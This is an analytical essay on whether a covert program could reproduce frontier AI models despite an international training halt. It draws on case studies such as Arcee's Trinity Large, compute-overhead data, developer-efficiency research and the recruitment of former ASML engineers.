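Arcee is the closest example of a small outsider working at a large scale. It began in 2023 as a business that adapted other developers' models for customers, and its 64 H100 GPUs were enough for that work. In July 2025 it released its first model trained from scratch, with 4.5 billion parameters. It then set aside nearly all its paying work to build one with 400 billion. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, quotes the company as admitting that it "had never pretrained anything remotely like this before".

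The team spent about two months choosing a design, looking for methods that a reputable laboratory had already used successfully. It adopted a newer training algorithm called Muon partly because the Chinese developers of Kimi had just trained a very large model with it. It turned down two other promising techniques because changing too many things at once would have made faults hard to trace. It first trained two smaller models, with 6 billion and 26 billion parameters, on 512 chips.

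This preparation helped, but the large run was still unstable. Lucas Atkins, who leads Arcee's technical work, told Interconnects that the run went badly for its first ten days. It looked just like the smaller models at the start, then collapsed at around a trillion tokens. After the team fixed the instability, the full run took 33 days on 2,048 B300 GPUs.

VentureBeat reports that those 33 days cost $20 million, but Arcee says the money covered computing, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. That was a large share of the company's total capital of just under $50 million, so its team of 13 could have afforded only a few failures.

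Thirteen is also an undercount. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out and manages computing, ran the clusters, and its engineers worked on the model itself. Sirovatka and colleagues name 23 people individually as authors, and seven of them, including the first two, work for Prime Intellect. A third company, DatologyAI, prepared all the pretraining text and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of it with AI. Atkins described this partnership as "almost an extension of our own research team". Arcee had experience in post-training, and it paid people who already had the know-how to do much of the rest.

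A secret program would find that difficult. It could replace the purchased text with a public dataset and accept a somewhat weaker model, but it would have no public substitute for a partner's engineers when a training run fails partway through. A state might already have such engineers, while a private group would have to learn by training on its own chips. Training a model of Trinity Large's size would take more than six years on 16 H100s. On 1,000 H100s it would take about 39 days, little longer than Arcee's own run, so a group with that many chips could start badly and try again.

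Even allowing for the help, Arcee's progress is strong evidence against a strict version of premise 2. In six months, a company that had trained only one small model from scratch went on to train one nearly 90 times larger. Arcee mainly aimed to match the basic version of GLM-4.5, which its chief competitors had since improved on, and Atkins was satisfied that it had reached that level.

### How many people an old result needs

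Developers who have built a model tend to say that building it again would take very few people. In OpenAI's 2025 recording about GPT-4.5, staff said that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. The original effort was far larger, but accounts differ on which model a remark about "hundreds of people" referred to. Deciphr AI's notes on the talk apply it to GPT-4.5, while press accounts apply it to GPT-4.

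Hugging Face's estimate that two or three people could pretrain a model like Llama 3 shows a similar fall in the labour needed. When the company organised the training of BLOOM, its open alternative to GPT-3, dozens of contributors worked for a year on the software, the text and its conversion into tokens. Most of what they built is now available to download. Even established developers borrow designs. Alibaba's first Qwen models used Llama's design, and Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3's.

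The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has also fallen. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took a fifth of that and scored far higher on a general index of ability, at 146 points against GPT-4's 126. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could train a model with as much computing as DeepSeek-V3.2 used in about four months, while 16 H100s would need about 21 years. A secret program with a thousand chips could therefore aim well above GPT-4 if it knew how to use them.

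Neither of these small numbers referred to people who have never trained a large model. The five to ten people at OpenAI would have two more years of experience, as well as the company's own code, data and monitoring tools. Hugging Face's number was for an experienced team doing only pretraining.

Teams have shrunk partly because of better software, cleaner data and tested designs, which beginners could also use. But beginners would lack what experienced teams learned from earlier mistakes. A Brown University graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2 said that a high school student could do it with Nvidia's training code and enough money. That may be true for a small model and a proven recipe. For a model like Llama 3, beginners would probably need more people, make more failed attempts and perhaps take an extra year, but this is a guess, since no project in the table began with complete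 beginners.

### Rich developers that fell behind

Large companies can fall far behind one another even when they have ample chips and experience. Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, and few teams had more practice. Its next family, Llama 4, came out in April 2025 to a mixed reception. VentureBeat reports that Yann LeCun, formerly a leading researcher at Meta, later admitted that the company had used several specialised versions of the model to raise its scores on outside tests. In February 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) observed that every open model people were talking about came from China, whereas once they had almost always been Llamas.

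xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a different problem. Its Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a month before OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computing as GPT-5, yet it scored slightly lower on the general index, 147 points against 150. Both computing figures are speculative and the margins of error on the scores overlap. Still, the comparison suggests that xAI got much less out of its chips.

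These cases show that money and hardware don't guarantee a leading position. They are weaker evidence that outsiders lack some secret skill, because Meta was an insider. Its engineers knew how to keep thousands of chips running and how to find faults, so Llama 4's problems probably came from choices about design, data or management. Hymans blames interference and poor organization for the problems of nuclear programs, and that explanation may fit Meta better than a lack of tacit knowledge.

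The setback was also fairly short. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155 on the same index when the best available models scored between 156 and 158. By then Meta had gone on an expensive hiring spree, which may have helped, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

For a treaty, it matters more that these companies fell behind by a standard a secret program might not need to meet. xAI spent several times what was necessary on a model that was close to the best in the world. A secret program with a thousand chips couldn't waste that much compute, but results that would embarrass Meta could be a great success for it.

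### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a running measure of how long one set of experienced developers takes to catch up with another. The usual method is to count the time between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open model to do so. *How far behind are open models?* applies this method to each test separately, at score intervals of five percentage points.

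On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models have trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in October 2025. More specialised tests usually show a wider gap. The most recent estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, is six to seven months for cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 is the strongest open model. A September test of spatial reasoning showed a gap of about seven months. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the US government's AI evaluation centre put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

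When the leading models are improving quickly, a lag of only a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In June 2026, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, equal to a closed model that was only 3.4 months older. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. The gap in practical usefulness seems to have narrowed during the summer, though. In August, Cloutier and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic so much money.

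The lag is probably longer than a gap in know-how alone would make it, because most of the leading open developers also have far less computing power than the American leaders. Distillation may shorten it. Whichever effect is larger, private know-how seems to give the best laboratories a lead of well under a year over competent rivals. Those rivals employ many specialists and train new models constantly, so a secret program could expect to be no faster than they are.

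The same figures also show how capable a model a secret program could download. If a halt began now, a hidden group would start from the best open-weight models, which would be roughly as capable as the leading models were four to eight months earlier.

### What copied ideas are worth with less computing

A developer with few chips can partly compensate by copying better methods. In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether copying could let companies compete with rivals that have ten times as much computing power. Many Chinese developers are in roughly this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

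Shared ideas narrow the gap only if followers gain more from them than leaders do. If both sides adopt the same improvement, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. Ideas travel in both directions, because researchers move between companies and leaders read followers' papers. Even a company that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while its rivals moved further ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them from having to find out what works.

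Epoch AI also doubts that smaller companies can invent better methods faster than the leaders. New methods need large tests, and some deliver their full benefit only in large training runs. It is more optimistic about distillation, which might narrow the gap several-fold. Overall, it thinks developers with a tenth of the computing power probably can't keep up at the frontier, although it doesn't rule out that they could and calls its evidence limited.

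Much of this reasoning changes under an international halt. The agreement would have stopped the leading companies, so a secret program could spend a year reproducing one known result without falling further behind. Others' ability to copy its improvements wouldn't matter either, because it would keep them secret.

The group would still face two of the obstacles. It would have to run its own experiments on far fewer chips than MiniMax has, and it would lose the steady supply of new papers and models that smaller companies rely on now. Epoch AI's argument therefore supports the view that hardware sets the limit on who can lead, but gives less reason to think that a hidden group would fail to reach a level that others had already passed.

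### Why the record could mislead

The most obvious weakness of this evidence is that failures often go unpublished. We know about EleutherAI's failure because the group worked in public and released what it had. A company that wasted its chips would have reason to keep quiet, so the table probably makes reproduction look easier than it is. Hugging Face describes a typical unhappy project: someone gets 100 H100s for three months and, six months later, has a model that nobody uses. It blames many such failures on the decision to train an unnecessary model rather than on bugs or badly chosen settings. If so, some of the unpublished failures have little to do with know-how, though nobody knows how many.

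Successes can stay hidden too. DeepMind kept Gopher unpublished for about a year, and Cottier thinks it did so partly to delay wide access to such a powerful model. Meanwhile, outsiders would have believed that nobody had overtaken GPT-3. A state that reproduced a leading model in secret might never appear in any table. Such omissions bias the record in the opposite direction, making reproduction look rarer and slower than it is.

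A lack of interest or chips can also cause long delays. The 17 months before Meta started on OPT-175B don't measure how hard GPT-3 was to copy. Cottier's studies suggest that lack of interest often caused delays, because interest in large language models rose sharply only after people saw what GPT-3 could do. A secret program would have a clear goal from the first day. If it already had its chips, the fairer comparison would be with the time teams spent working, which was 78 days for OPT-175B and six months for Trinity Large.

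Those working times come from teams that worked openly. They could call a chip supplier, hire a specialist for a month, show a strange loss curve to a friend at another company, or ask a program's developer why it had crashed. Arcee used such help heavily, and even EleutherAI's volunteers had support from a cloud company. The laser builders Collins studied depended on the same kind of contact. None of these projects shows how long a team would need if it had to work in secret and without outside help.

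## How much skill is worth in computing power

A team that has to work alone will make more mistakes than the teams described so far. Mistakes in training mostly waste computing power, and a group might have enough to absorb the waste. But premise 3 of the know-how argument is that more chips or more time cannot make up for missing know-how. Testing this premise requires an estimate of how much computing power skill is worth. Beginners who waste half of their computing power would match experts if they had twice as many chips, but if they waste 99%, a small hidden cluster would be nearly useless to them.

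### How skill saves computing

In his work on GPT-3, Cottier proposed a simple model of how skill substitutes for computing power. A skilled team gets higher utilization (U) from its chips and has a lower overhead factor (K), which is a project's total computing divided by the computing in its final run. It also usually pays less per chip-hour, because the best teams tend to work for companies that own their hardware. For a given budget, doubling U doubles the size of the final run, while doubling K or the price halves it.

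Cottier used the model to estimate what a team would need to repeat GPT-3's training on A100 chips. With $1 million, it would need a utilization of 0.5, a K of 2 and its own hardware at about 30% of the rental price, which he thought only the top laboratories could manage. With $10 million, it could rent chips with a one-year discount and would need only a utilization of 0.3 and a K of 5, which he thought four people with two years of combined experience could achieve. By his estimates, ten times the money would make up for most of the difference between a modest team and one of the world's best.

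He was about 70% confident in these conclusions and pointed out flaws in the model. For example, utilization doesn't rise linearly with experience, and the model leaves out the extra months a weaker team would need.

A secret program that already owns its chips has no rental price to consider, so the model becomes shorter:

computing left for the final run = peak speed × time × U ÷ K

### How much goes on tests and failed runs

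Cottier assumed that K, the ratio of a project's total computing to that of its final run, is about 3 for an experienced developer, with a range of 2 to 5. A researcher at an AI company had told him that preliminary work almost certainly takes at least as much computing as the final run, which implies a K of at least 2. The same researcher would not have been shocked if a team learning from scratch needed ten times as much for preliminary work as for the final run. Cottier therefore associated a K of 2 with top developers and a K of around 10 with amateurs, though the figure for amateurs rests on little more than that remark.

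Developers have since published real numbers. Hugging Face used 276,480 chip-hours for SmolLM3's main pretraining run, including some downtime, and another 161,280 for more than 100 tests, the restart and debugging, which gives a K of about 1.6. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million chip-hours for the Olmo 3 models, of which the final runs took 1.49 million. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final runs' share of R&D compute spending for three whole companies, partly from documents that two of them published before selling shares. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) gives separate figures for each part of Moshi, a speech model.

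| Project | Share of computing in final runs | K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 67% | 1.5 |
| SmolLM3, pretraining | 63% | 1.6 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining only | 32% | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3, all stages | 18% | 5.6 |
| MiniMax | 23% of spending | 4.4 |
| Zhipu AI | 12% of spending | 8.1 |
| OpenAI in 2024 | 10% of spending | 10 |
| Moshi, by part and stage | 0.9% to 15.5% | 6 to 110 |

OpenAI has one of the highest K values in the table and EleutherAI's volunteers have the lowest, so a high K is not a sign of inexperience. The company figures include basic research, the generation of training data and unreleased models, so they overstate the overhead of any single model. But the Olmo 3 figures come from direct measurement of a strong team, and its K was about 40 for mid-training and the choice of data mixture. The team was inventing a recipe with at least six stages, each with its own settings to find.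 For an earlier set of models with a simpler process, Morrison and colleagues report a K of about 2.

EleutherAI had a low K because it had little computing power for tests. Its members had already trained several smaller models, and one of the project's leaders told Cottier that they did less testing than they should have and "probably got a bit lucky".

K depends on ambition and budget as well as skill. Beginners who copy a proven recipe can run few tests and accept a higher risk that something goes wrong. Outright failures also seem to use only a modest share of computing. They took around a tenth of Moshi's development computing, and the restart and debugging took about a tenth of the total for SmolLM3. Much of the rest went to searching for better methods, and a group content with a published method can skip a good part of that search.

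Denain and Wu looked for signs of this among companies behind the leaders. MiniMax puts a larger share into final runs than OpenAI, but Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. For a hidden group of beginners, a K of 10 is best read as a pessimistic assumption, and it would be too high if the group closely followed someone else's recipe.

### A worked example

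Running at peak speed for a year, 1,000 H100s could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations and 16 could perform 5.0 × 10²³. The table applies the formula to three teams. The values of U are assumptions, but known results suggest what is reasonable. EleutherAI's volunteers reached about 0.38 on A100s and Hugging Face about 0.3 on H100s, while Google reported between 0.46 and 0.58 for its PaLM model, depending on how it was measured. A value of 0.2 for beginners is therefore rather pessimistic. The middle row uses Cottier's figures for the four people with two years of experience between them.

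| Team | U | K | Final run on 1,000 H100s in a year | Final run on 16 H100s in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.4 | 2 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Some experience | 0.3 | 5 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²² FLOP |
| Beginners | 0.2 | 10 | 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²² FLOP |

With 1,000 chips, the experts could complete nearly five training runs the size of Trinity Large's (1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), and the team with some experience could complete one. The beginners would have enough computing for about half of such a run, which is still twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP).

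With 16 chips, even the experts would have only a third of the total computing used to train GPT-3, which is roughly what Cottier thought would be enough to match GPT-3 under DeepMind's later rules. The beginners would have about a thirtieth, so their run would only just reach 10²² FLOP, the size at which the draft treaty starts to require approval.

In this example, inexperience reduces the computing available for the final run by a factor of ten, with a factor of two from lower utilization and a factor of five from greater overhead. The larger cluster has about 62 times as many chips as the smaller one, so beginners with 1,000 chips would still have about six times as much computing for their final run as experts with 16. Hardware can make up for missing skill here, which contradicts premise 3 as stated. But a hidden group may not be able to get ten times as many chips without being caught.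 It would then need ten years to do what experts with the same number of chips could do in one.

The ten-year estimate for the larger cluster is too pessimistic, because beginners improve. Suppose a group with 1,000 chips wastes its first year and then performs like the team in the middle row. It could finish a run the size of Trinity Large's about eight months later, or 20 months after starting. Experts would need two and a half months, so inexperience would have delayed the group by about a year and a half. With 16 chips, a run the size of SmolLM3's (1.9 × 10²³ FLOP) would take the experts almost two years and the team with some experience more than six. The beginners would need 19 years at their starting level, and would have far fewer chances to improve than they would with the larger cluster.

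The Olmo 3 accounts show the same contrast without any assumptions about skill. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could repeat all of that project's 8.34 million chip-hours, including every test and failed run, in just under a year, while 16 H100s would need 59 years.

### Computing and skill in 809 models

Two teams can put the same amount of computing into a final run and end up with very different models, and Cottier's formula doesn't capture that difference. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure it. They collected the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, along with known or estimated figures for training computing. They then fitted this equation:

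log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training FLOP) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. The period effect covers progress that all developers share. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is whatever lets one company regularly get better scores than others from the same computing power. The remainder is specific to each model.

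Multiplying the computing power by ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so a model that would have scored 50% with the experts' computing power would score 31% with a tenth of it. That is roughly what the beginners in the worked example would lose.

Mertens and colleagues also convert a developer's advantage into an amount of computing, by dividing the developer effect by the 0.79 and raising ten to the result. Microsoft's effect is 1.41, so its models are as good as those small developers train with about 60 times the computing. Nvidia has the largest advantage, at 61 times, while Google's is about 6, Meta's about 5 and DeepSeek's only 2.3. Shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024.

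For the very best models, all of this mattered much less than computing power. The top model at the start of the period was Meta's Llama 2, which had 70 billion parameters and scored 30%. At the end it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% and, by an outside estimate, used nearly 5,000 times as much computing power. Computing power explains 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which the paper rounds to 80–90% for leading models in general. GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model and reached the top through size. The estimate of its computing power is very uncertain, but scale was still the main cause of progress at the top when the researchers left out all models with such estimates.

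The results for smaller models are very different. Among major developers, the computing power needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50 over the period. Shared progress and the companies' own methods contributed about equally to the drop.

Models from the same company also varied a great deal in efficiency. Measured against their own company's norm and adjusted for release date, the most efficient tenth of models from the ten main developers got at least 41 times as much from their computing power as the least efficient tenth. On a mathematics test, the gap was 186 times. Some of this variation comes from specialization, since a model tuned for mathematics will do well on a mathematics test. But a company's know-how can't be a very reliable asset if its own results vary this much.

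### Why both sides can use this result

Skill would matter most to small secret programs, because they have the least hardware to make up for a lack of it. Critics of the know-how argument can point out that computing power explains nearly all of the leading models' advantage, so a group with enough chips could presumably use brute force too. Defenders can answer that no small secret program will have enough chips to train a leading model. Its models would be among the smaller ones, where developers differ by factors much larger than the tenfold loss in the worked example.

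The defender's reply is fair, but it assumes the developer effects measure skill. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and "teacher models" as part of the secret sauce, so a company that trains on another model's answers appears more skilled. This probably explains a good part of the two largest effects. Microsoft trained its small Phi models heavily on text written by larger models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, which reached 15% with the least computing, by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller version to imitate the original. Minitron's total doesn't include the computing used to make the original.

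A hidden group could do the same with any open-weight model. Epoch AI expects distillation to cut the computing power needed several-fold across a wide range of abilities, and the reduction can be far larger on a narrow test. For the small models trained on R1's answers, it was orders of magnitude on a mathematics test.

The comparison group also represents beginners poorly. In the data, 770 of the models were built from only 211 base models, so most of the small developers were adapting someone else's model, which takes much less skill than training one from scratch. Beginners whose runs failed would not have uploaded anything. The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, so they offer very little evidence about reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of the work.

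These problems bias the developer effects in both directions, but the effects can still be used to make the worked example more pessimistic. Suppose the beginners' methods were five times less efficient than the experts', which is about the size of Meta's lead over small developers. Their total disadvantage would then be fiftyfold, and their 1,000 chips would be worth about 20 in the hands of experts. That would nearly vindicate premise 3, but such a large disadvantage is hard to believe for a group that downloads the Olmo 3 data and recipe.

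### Whether more experiments can replace better researchers

Chips can also make up for missing skill by letting a team find out what it doesn't know. Economists study a related question, whether researchers and research computing can replace each other at AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing as wages rose and chips became cheaper. They used these changes to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. Above one, plenty of one input can largely replace the other, and at zero a company needs both in fixed proportion.

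One version of the study's model gave an estimate of 2.6, and another gave about zero. The second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the company's largest models. A secret program with a fixed, fairly modest target would have less need to scale up its experiments, so the first estimate may suit it better. But the study has only 27 yearly observations and treats all employees as equally skilled, so it is weak evidence about what experience is worth.

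*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines the computing behind 36 improvements to pretraining that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each one, Barnett estimated the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware from the original research. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine needed hardware but almost no computing, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, which can be checked without training a whole model.

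The most striking case is the transformer, the basic design of nearly all language models since 2017. Its inventors used a machine whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Their published experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which 16 H100s at 40% utilization could repeat in under two hours.

These figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the discoveries built on, and later tests that confirmed them at full scale. Barnett notes these omissions but adds that researchers with fewer chips could also have used them more efficiently. The computing power behind new discoveries rises about 2.5-fold each year, and if this continues, the typical discovery in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. A small group could therefore easily rediscover the methods of 2017, but perhaps not those of 2028.

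### Gains that appear only at large scale

Counting discoveries gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much computing each one saved. They started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without various improvements and could account for less than a factor of ten. Most of the improvements cut the computing needed by less than half, and together they saved less than separate tests would suggest.

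Unlike the others, two changes became more valuable as the amount of computing grew. One was the move to the transformer from an older design, the LSTM. In small runs, the transformer needed about an eighth as much computing as the LSTM to reach one level of loss and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a lower one. Extended to a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend implies a factor of about 350. The other was DeepMind's 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on, which reduced the computing needed by a factor of 3.7 at the same scale. Together, the two changes account for an estimated 88% of the progress the study could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

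Experts disagree about how much algorithmic gains grow with scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for gains of this kind and found that they had probably been small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the newer finding by Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive, which seems too strong. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for these comparisons had 29 million parameters, so the factor of 350 comes from extending a trend far beyond the models they tested.

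If they are right, researchers with a small cluster could overlook a valuable method because it may look unimpressive in a small test. They suggest that limits on computing could slow the discovery of new methods, whereas Barnett concludes that such limits would not slow it dramatically. The transformer fits their view poorly. It is the largest gain of all, and most of its value appeared later and at larger scale, but eight old chips were still enough to show that it was better.

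A secret program would get the two big gains without having to discover them, because both have been public for years and any standard recipe includes them. A hidden cluster is also not small by the standards of this research. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization would reach 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about 24 days. The group could not discover methods that help only in much larger runs, but it would have no use for those methods at its scale.

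The group would be more exposed to settings that work in a test of a few days but are wrong for a run of a year. Experts have made this mistake. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule, which DeepMind later corrected, that recommended models too large for the amount of training text. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of their experiments. Within the range they had tested, the rule did about as well as the correct one, and it wasted much computing power only in larger runs. A group with 1,000 chips could check such a rule in several weeks, but the same check would take years on 16 chips.

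## Whether a secret program could find and keep the people

A group with few chips can do little trial and error, so it would gain a great deal from hiring someone who already knows how to train a large model. Premise 4 of the know-how argument is that a secret program cannot hire such people. That could be true because hardly anyone has the skill, because those who have it would refuse to join, or because a program that hired them could not stay secret for long.

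### How many people have the skill

Scher and colleagues roughly estimated the number of AI researchers to judge whether inspectors could keep track of them under the draft treaty. The estimates range from a few hundred to tens of millions, depending on the level of skill.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | A common belief in the field, and one executive's figure of under 150 |
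| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributors to six well-known models, with an allowance for other companies |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | 8 million users of Hugging Face, 4.8 million students of one online course |

The smallest figure comes from David Luan, then head of an AI research laboratory at Amazon, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model. A secret program aiming below the frontier would have far less to spend and to invent. According to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, pushing the frontier takes about ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Its example is Tülu 3, a post-training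 recipe with more than 20 authors. Two to four focused engineers could apply the same methods now that they are public.

The figure of 5,000 is closer to what a secret program would need, but it includes some people without the right skills and misses many who have them. Publications on the six models list 2,708 contributors, and Scher and colleagues nearly doubled that to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail for their contributors to be counted. Not all contributors are engineers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) found that almost a quarter of the 197 people listed as authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper worked in data annotation, business or compliance. The count also leaves out smaller developers such as Hugging Face and Arcee, as well as people who have left the industry.

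The relevant people have helped train a model with at least a billion parameters and have dealt with its faults. There are probably more than 5,000 of them, because small companies and universities also train such models, but probably fewer than 70,000, because many people at AI conferences have never managed a large training run. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier work. That seems high for frontier work but about right for a program that only reproduces known results.

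Cottier had in mind a core team of four experienced people. If there are 20,000 such people, a group would need to recruit one in every 5,000. The skill is therefore not rare enough by itself to make premise 4 true, so the premise depends on people's unwillingness to join or on the chance that someone talks.

### Where DeepSeek found its staff

Zegart and Johnston also used a public catalogue of research papers to trace the careers of DeepSeek's authors. Their first study covered the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose careers the researchers could trace, 145 had only studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had spent time at an American institution, and most of those are now in China.

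A core group of thirty-one people appears on all seven papers. The same number appeared on all of the first five, so the original group seems to have stayed together from early 2024 to April 2026. Ten of them have never had an affiliation outside China.

Press reports had credited DeepSeek's success to young and untested staff. Zegart and Johnston disagree, because the core team had a median of 501 citations per author, compared with 338 for OpenAI's report on o1. But citations measure academic standing and are weak evidence that someone can find a fault in a training run. Their catalogue also seems to confuse some authors with namesakes, since the listed employers include a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company. These problems don't affect the broader finding that a country with good universities and its own AI companies can staff a leading laboratory mostly from home. Its government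 would therefore not need to recruit abroad for a secret program.

### The former ASML engineers

A government without the right experts at home can try to hire them from elsewhere. The clearest recent example is China's effort to build extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes how former ASML engineers built a prototype in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen. They finished it in early 2025, and by December it could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip. The Chinese government wants working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML took 18 years to go from its first working prototype to commercial chips.

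China began an aggressive search for semiconductor experts abroad in 2019, offering help buying a home and signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The Shenzhen team included Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML and so had fewer professional obligations. Reuters' sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without these veterans. The project is also training about 100 recent graduates, who take apart and reassemble components from older machines and receive a bonus for each success.

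Trade-secret law did little to stop staff from leaving. ASML's employees sign confidentiality agreements, but the company has found them difficult to enforce across borders. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it had accused of stealing trade secrets. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to operate in Beijing with Chinese government support.

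This account depends mainly on unnamed people with knowledge of the project. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) repeats the main findings but doesn't confirm them independently. In a separate dispute in June 2026, American officials told ASML that one of its complete machines might be operating in China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports the company's denial. According to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026), nobody had published supporting evidence by late July.

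Gilli and colleagues argue that even a complete machine would not give China everything it needs. Chinese engineers would still lack experience gained through trial and error, knowledge of how to make thousands of processes work together, and ASML's relationships with suppliers. Former ASML employees can bring much of the experience but not the suppliers. Reuters' sources say the prototype lags mostly because the team has struggled to obtain optics like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. A secret AI program that already had its chips would have no comparable gap, so experienced staff would probably take it further.

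The case is strong evidence that a wealthy state can recruit experts for secret work, which contradicts premise 4 for that kind of program. It is weaker evidence about recruitment under a treaty, because the ASML veterans risked a lawsuit over confidentiality, while someone who joined a secret AI program might risk prison in most of the world.

### A state's covert project

Scher describes three kinds of possible violator: a covert state project, an established developer and a poorly funded group of researchers. They would face very different problems in finding and keeping staff. A state has the most to offer. It can pay well, present the work as a national duty and protect its recruits from foreign courts. If it has an AI industry, it can also borrow whole teams that already work together.

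Foreign recruitment is riskier because experts who turn down an offer still know about it. Two current ASML employees told Reuters that recruiters from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that helps coordinate the lithography work, had been approaching them since at least 2020.

Secrecy would make the team less productive. In the lithography project, managers keep teams apart so that nobody knows what the others are doing. Staff on Huawei's semiconductor teams often sleep at work and cannot go home during the week. Interconnects, by contrast, recommends that teams training language models avoid closed-off groups so that people can quickly build on one another's successes. This advice draws partly on private conversations with leaders of frontier laboratories. Interconnects also warns that a project can fail when senior managers impose technical decisions that the experiments don't support,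 which is one of the problems Hymans found in nuclear programs.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) expect a similar conflict in any AI company that tries to protect its methods from the most capable spies. The strictest measures they describe include isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They think these would probably change how the whole organization works.

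A state could limit the harm from secrecy by keeping the team small. The core groups that train leading models stay small even as their companies grow, according to Interconnects, and they benefit from working in one room. Thirty people in one building can talk freely. They would still lose the advice of outside colleagues, but with 1,000 chips they could make up for much of that loss by running experiments. Secrecy would therefore probably slow a competent state project by months, or longer if officials divided the work among many sites.

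### An established developer that breaks the rules

An AI company that broke the agreement would have no recruitment problem, because it would already employ experienced engineers. It would also have its own code, data and records of past failures. Premise 4 is therefore false for this kind of violator as a claim about skill.

Such a company would have a harder time hiding the work from its own employees. Inspectors would know the company exists, and Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside such companies. He also proposes having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way. He concedes that a very competent violator could get around the signed statements.

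A hidden team inside a company would have to work without most of its colleagues. Training a model normally involves people who run the clusters, prepare the data, build the tests and maintain the software, and many of them would notice a large unexplained project. Without them, the team would lose part of what makes the company good at training models. It would still start with more experience than almost any other group, and it would need to learn little to repeat a result the company had already achieved.

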